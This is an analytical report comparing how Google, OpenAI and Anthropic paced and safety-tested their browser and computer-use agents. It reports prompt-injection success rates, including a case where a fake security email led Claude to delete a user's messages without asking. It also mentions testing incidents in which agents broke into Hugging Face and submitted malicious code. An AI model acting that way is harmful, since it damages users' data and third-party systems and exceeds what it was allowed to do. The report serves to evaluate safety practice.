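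Outside tests should continue, because they are one of the few checks on Google's own account of its models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a section on independent testing of that model's cybersecurity abilities. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Google had made sure the three companies knew about the break-ins and had worked with its testing partner on changes to the tests. Irregular said it had fixed the known problems.

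The public found out much later. Irregular said the relevant AI companies had known since late July, and several of Google's rivals disclosed similar incidents over the summer. Google confirmed its own incident on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it.

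## How Google's pace compared with Anthropic's and OpenAI's

Google usually released its agents later than Anthropic and OpenAI, by three months to almost a year. The table pairs each Google release with the most similar rival release.

| Kind of access | Rival's release | Google's release | Google's timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use for all developers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, 7 October 2025 | 350 days later |
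| Web agent for US subscribers to the top plan | OpenAI's Operator, 23 January 2025 | Project Mariner, 20 May 2025 | 117 days later |
| Agent inside the company's chatbot | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | Gemini Agent, November 2025 | About four months later |
| Agent built into a browser | ChatGPT Atlas, 21 October 2025 | Auto browse in Chrome, 28 January 2026 | 99 days later |
| Small test of a Chrome extension | Claude for Chrome, 26 August 2025 | Project Mariner, 11 December 2024 | 258 days earlier |

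The 350-day gap is partly due to Anthropic's unusual speed. Anthropic let any developer try computer use on the day it announced the feature. When OpenAI first offered developers its own computer-use model, in March 2025, it limited access to those it selected, much as Google was doing with UiPath and Automation Anywhere by May.

Google kept pace with Anthropic and OpenAI on coding agents. It gave Jules to testers in December 2024, two months before Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited research preview. All three companies widened access in May 2025. OpenAI released Codex to Pro, Team and Enterprise subscribers on 16 May, Google opened Jules to everyone on 20 May, and Anthropic made Claude Code generally available on 22 May. Only Jules was free. All three companies were probably more comfortable releasing coding agents because users can easily discard the agents' work.

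### Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasons

All three companies cited safety, but Anthropic used it as an argument for releasing early. Anthropic reasoned in *Developing a computer use model* that computer use mostly lets a model apply skills it already has, so the main concern was present-day harm. Future models might pose catastrophic risks, and computer use could make those worse. Anthropic therefore preferred to start on the safety problems while its models needed only "AI Safety Level 2" safeguards, which it already had in place, rather than add computer use for the first time to a much more dangerous model.

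This is a good argument against delay for its own sake. Google's models became more capable while it waited, and by mid-2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered one of Google's own early warnings about cyberattacks. But early release still leaves the first users to put up with a weak agent's mistakes. Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks across a whole computer, where people generally score 70–75%. While Anthropic was recording its launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. It also advertised Claude as the first frontier model with computer use in public beta, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to be early as well.

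OpenAI described its approach as iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and using real-world experience to make them safer. It gave Operator only to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan, which *Introducing Operator* (2025) called "starting small". The *Operator System Card* (2025) gives a more specific reason for the limit. OpenAI had asked outside testers in twenty countries to attack the agent without causing real harm, because Operator was on the live internet. Their findings might therefore have missed the worst cases, so OpenAI wanted to monitor a small group of real users before expanding access.

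Google did much the same four months later, when it released Mariner to Americans on its own most expensive plan. The two agents also had similar safeguards. Operator handed control back to the user for logins and payment details, asked for approval before placing an order or sending an email, and refused banking transactions. It could run several tasks at once, but it paused on email and other sensitive sites if the user stopped watching. This kept some of the close supervision that Google gave up when it moved Mariner to the cloud.

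### How the rivals widened access

Anthropic was more careful when it released a browser agent to consumers than it had been with developers. It limited the Claude for Chrome pilot to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan and, like Google, called the people it wanted "trusted testers". Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that the company tried 123 prompt injections on the agent before the pilot. They succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email posing as a security notice got Claude to delete the user's messages without asking.

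In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks, but doubted that any amount of testing would be enough. Two days before the pilot, he had called the whole idea of an agent in a browser extension "fatally flawed". If he is right, Google's slower schedule would not have made the original Mariner safe either, since it was also an agent in a browser extension.

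Anthropic later opened the extension to all Max subscribers and wrote that improvements in its safety had informed the decision. In tests Anthropic published, an automated attacker succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 with the original safeguards, but 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved ones. Anthropic warned that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk. Although Anthropic was testing its own product, the results connect the wider release to a measured reduction in risk. Google did not publish comparable figures when it widened access to Mariner or Gemini Spark.

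OpenAI's test results were less reassuring when it gave many more people access to its agent. It released ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, and acknowledged in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that the overall risk was higher than before. In one test, attackers tried to make the agent fetch private data and leak it. The new agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for a version of Operator built on OpenAI's o3 model, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The test covered only the model's own behaviour, not the monitors and confirmations OpenAI had added.

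OpenAI also left out the European Economic Area and Switzerland at first. Google made a similar exclusion with its free Gemini agent in 2026. The similarity strengthens the case that European rules, rather than Google's own caution, explain that delay.

### What each company published about safety

Of the three companies, OpenAI published the most detailed evidence about its first web agent. Before adding safeguards, it gave Operator 100 tasks like those it expected from users, and counted 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that having Operator ask users for confirmation reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%, and Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. In a separate set of 31 prompt injections, 23% succeeded,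 down from 62% without any defences.

Google DeepMind described the same dangers and similar safeguards in its October 2025 card for the Computer Use model, but did not give figures like these. For example, it wrote that the model was supposed to ask before making a purchase, but did not report how often the model failed to ask.

According to the card, Google DeepMind also excluded the model from its Frontier Safety Framework because the model could only control browser and mobile interfaces. The framework is Google DeepMind's policy for testing whether its models have capabilities that could cause severe harm. It was up to date, as Google DeepMind had issued version 3.0 only 15 days earlier.

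The reason is weak, because an agent can do a great deal through a browser. OpenAI had tested Operator for severe risks because it could use one. In 60% of attempts, Operator registered with a cloud provider and started a powerful rented computer. In all ten attempts at another task, it logged in to a DNA supplier's website and reached the page for uploading an order. OpenAI still rated the risks as low, partly because Operator kept misreading long strings of characters, such as DNA sequences and passwords for software. A later model might not have that weakness, which is a good reason to test each new agent.

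However, Google had already assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it used to build the Computer Use model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, covers cyberattacks, weapons, AI research and deception. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach a "critical capability level" in any of these areas. Google uses that term for the point at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards.

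Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. A model reaches the critical level if it can make high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six of twelve hard challenges, set at the level of an experienced security professional, although Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded once in up to 50 attempts. Google concluded that a model might reach the critical level within months, and promised to test more often and work faster on safeguards.

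The earlier assessment makes the exclusion less alarming. In the cyber tests, Google let Gemini run commands and write programs, which are more useful to a hacker than clicking through web pages. But Google then trained the model further to operate browsers, and the card gives no sign that Google repeated the tests. Given the warning, repeating at least the cyber tests would have been sensible.

Anthropic included computer use when it assessed the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of Google's framework, and concluded that level 2 safeguards were still enough. Government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain also tested the model before release. But Anthropic gave no rates for mistakes or successful prompt injections in its launch posts, so outsiders learned less about Claude's everyday reliability than about Operator's three months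 later.

Google's disclosure looks better when compared with the rest of the industry. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found agent-specific system cards for only four: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30. However, the count of system cards only shows whether a company published one, and the Google and OpenAI cards differ greatly in how informative they are.

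### Whether waiting produced a better agent

By October 2025 Google had a strong model for browsers. Its card compared the model with three from its rivals.

| Benchmark | Who ran the tests | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Browserbase | 65.7% | 55.0% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| WebVoyager | Browserbase | 79.9% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 61.0% |
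| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | Google DeepMind | 69.7% | 56.0% | 62.1% | No access |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | Each model's developer | Not supported | 61.4% | 42.2% | 38.1% |

The Browserbase results are the fairest comparison because Browserbase, which provides browsers for AI agents, ran all the models on the same platform and tasks, and people judged the results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) also describes Google's own run of Online-Mind2Web, in which three people judged each task and the benchmark's organisers checked the outcome. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scored 69.0% there, compared with 61.3% for Operator.

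OpenAI's model scored 17 points lower in Browserbase's test than Operator did on the official leaderboard for the same benchmark. Given that much difference between two setups, Gemini's lead of less than five points over Claude Sonnet 4 looks unreliable. Oddly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the older Sonnet 4 on Online-Mind2Web but much better on desktop tasks.

After the wait, Google gave developers a model that was probably the best at using websites but could not yet control a desktop. Anthropic had offered developers desktop control from the start. Claude's best reported OSWorld score was 22.0% at launch, when Anthropic allowed it extra steps, and rose to 61.4% during the year that Google's developers were waiting. The early release may have helped, since Anthropic had asked developers for feedback, but its models were improving at most things during that year.

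### What early release gained the rivals

OpenAI was early with browser agents but did not gain a lasting audience for them. Stephanie Palazzolo and Sri Muppidi of The Information reported, citing a person with knowledge of the effort, that ChatGPT agent peaked at four million paying weekly users around its launch. That was about 11% of ChatGPT's paying users, and within a few months the number had fallen below one million. OpenAI had hoped that 10% of all ChatGPT users, or about 68 million people, would use the agent each week. The company also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

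The same person said people did not know what to do with a general-purpose web agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also lists problems with speed, reliability and security. Mariner drew the same complaints, so Google would probably have met the same indifference if it had opened Mariner to everyone in January 2025. OpenAI has since deprecated Atlas as well.

By March 2026 the companies had turned to other kinds of agent. The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI*, which summarises Wired's report on the Mariner team, describes OpenAI moving to specialised tools, such as a shopping agent, and Anthropic developing its coding agents into general assistants. Demand for these agents was much greater. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI announced a combined total of more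 than 10 million weekly users for Codex, its coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, a newer agent for office tasks. The figure does not show how many people used Codex.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have benefited more from what they learned than from the customers they gained. Both saw how real people used their agents, though Google was learning some of this from its testers. Their extra experience did not prevent serious incidents during testing in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project.

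### Caution, an unready product or commercial strategy

Mariner reached subscribers after Operator, apparently in part because Google held its agent to a higher standard before selling it, whether to protect its users or its reputation. Google had reported a WebVoyager score of 83.5% in December 2024, and six weeks later OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) gave 87% for the model behind Operator. Self-reported scores are hard to compare, but these do not suggest that OpenAI had a finished product and Google did not. OpenAI charged for Operator even though its reliability varied widely by task. In OpenAI's own trials, Operator added a shopping list to a task app ten times out of ten, but found a suitable townhouse in Seattle only three times out of ten.

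Unfinished technology better explains the delay of the Computer Use model. Google missed its summer deadline, then released a model that led on browser tasks but still lacked desktop control.

The evidence that caution slowed Google is strongest in December 2024. By May 2025 Google was talking about "Shipping at a relentless pace" instead of a gradual approach. Pichai told the I/O audience that Google wanted to get its best models "into your hands and our products ASAP", and did not mention prompt injection when he discussed agents. Google had also released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that critics considered this a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Fortune also reported that OpenAI did not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, so Google was not unusual in this. But Google's slower release of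 agents is very unlikely to have come from a general policy of caution.

Google's early ban on entering card details suggests that it may still have been more careful with agents than with chatbots. But its shortest delay of the four, 99 days behind OpenAI, was in the riskiest setting, a browser where the user is logged in, which suggests that caution did not set the whole schedule. The shorter delay need not mean that Google took less care, since it did some of its most thorough safety engineering for that product.

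Commercial strategy helps explain why the delays varied so much. Each company tended to start with the customers it already had. Anthropic, which earns much of its money from developers, began with them, and OpenAI began with ChatGPT subscribers. Google had less need to hurry because it could add an agent to Chrome, which people were already using, while OpenAI had to persuade people to install a new browser, Atlas. Google also had a reason to be careful, since a serious flaw in Chrome could affect far more people than one in Atlas.
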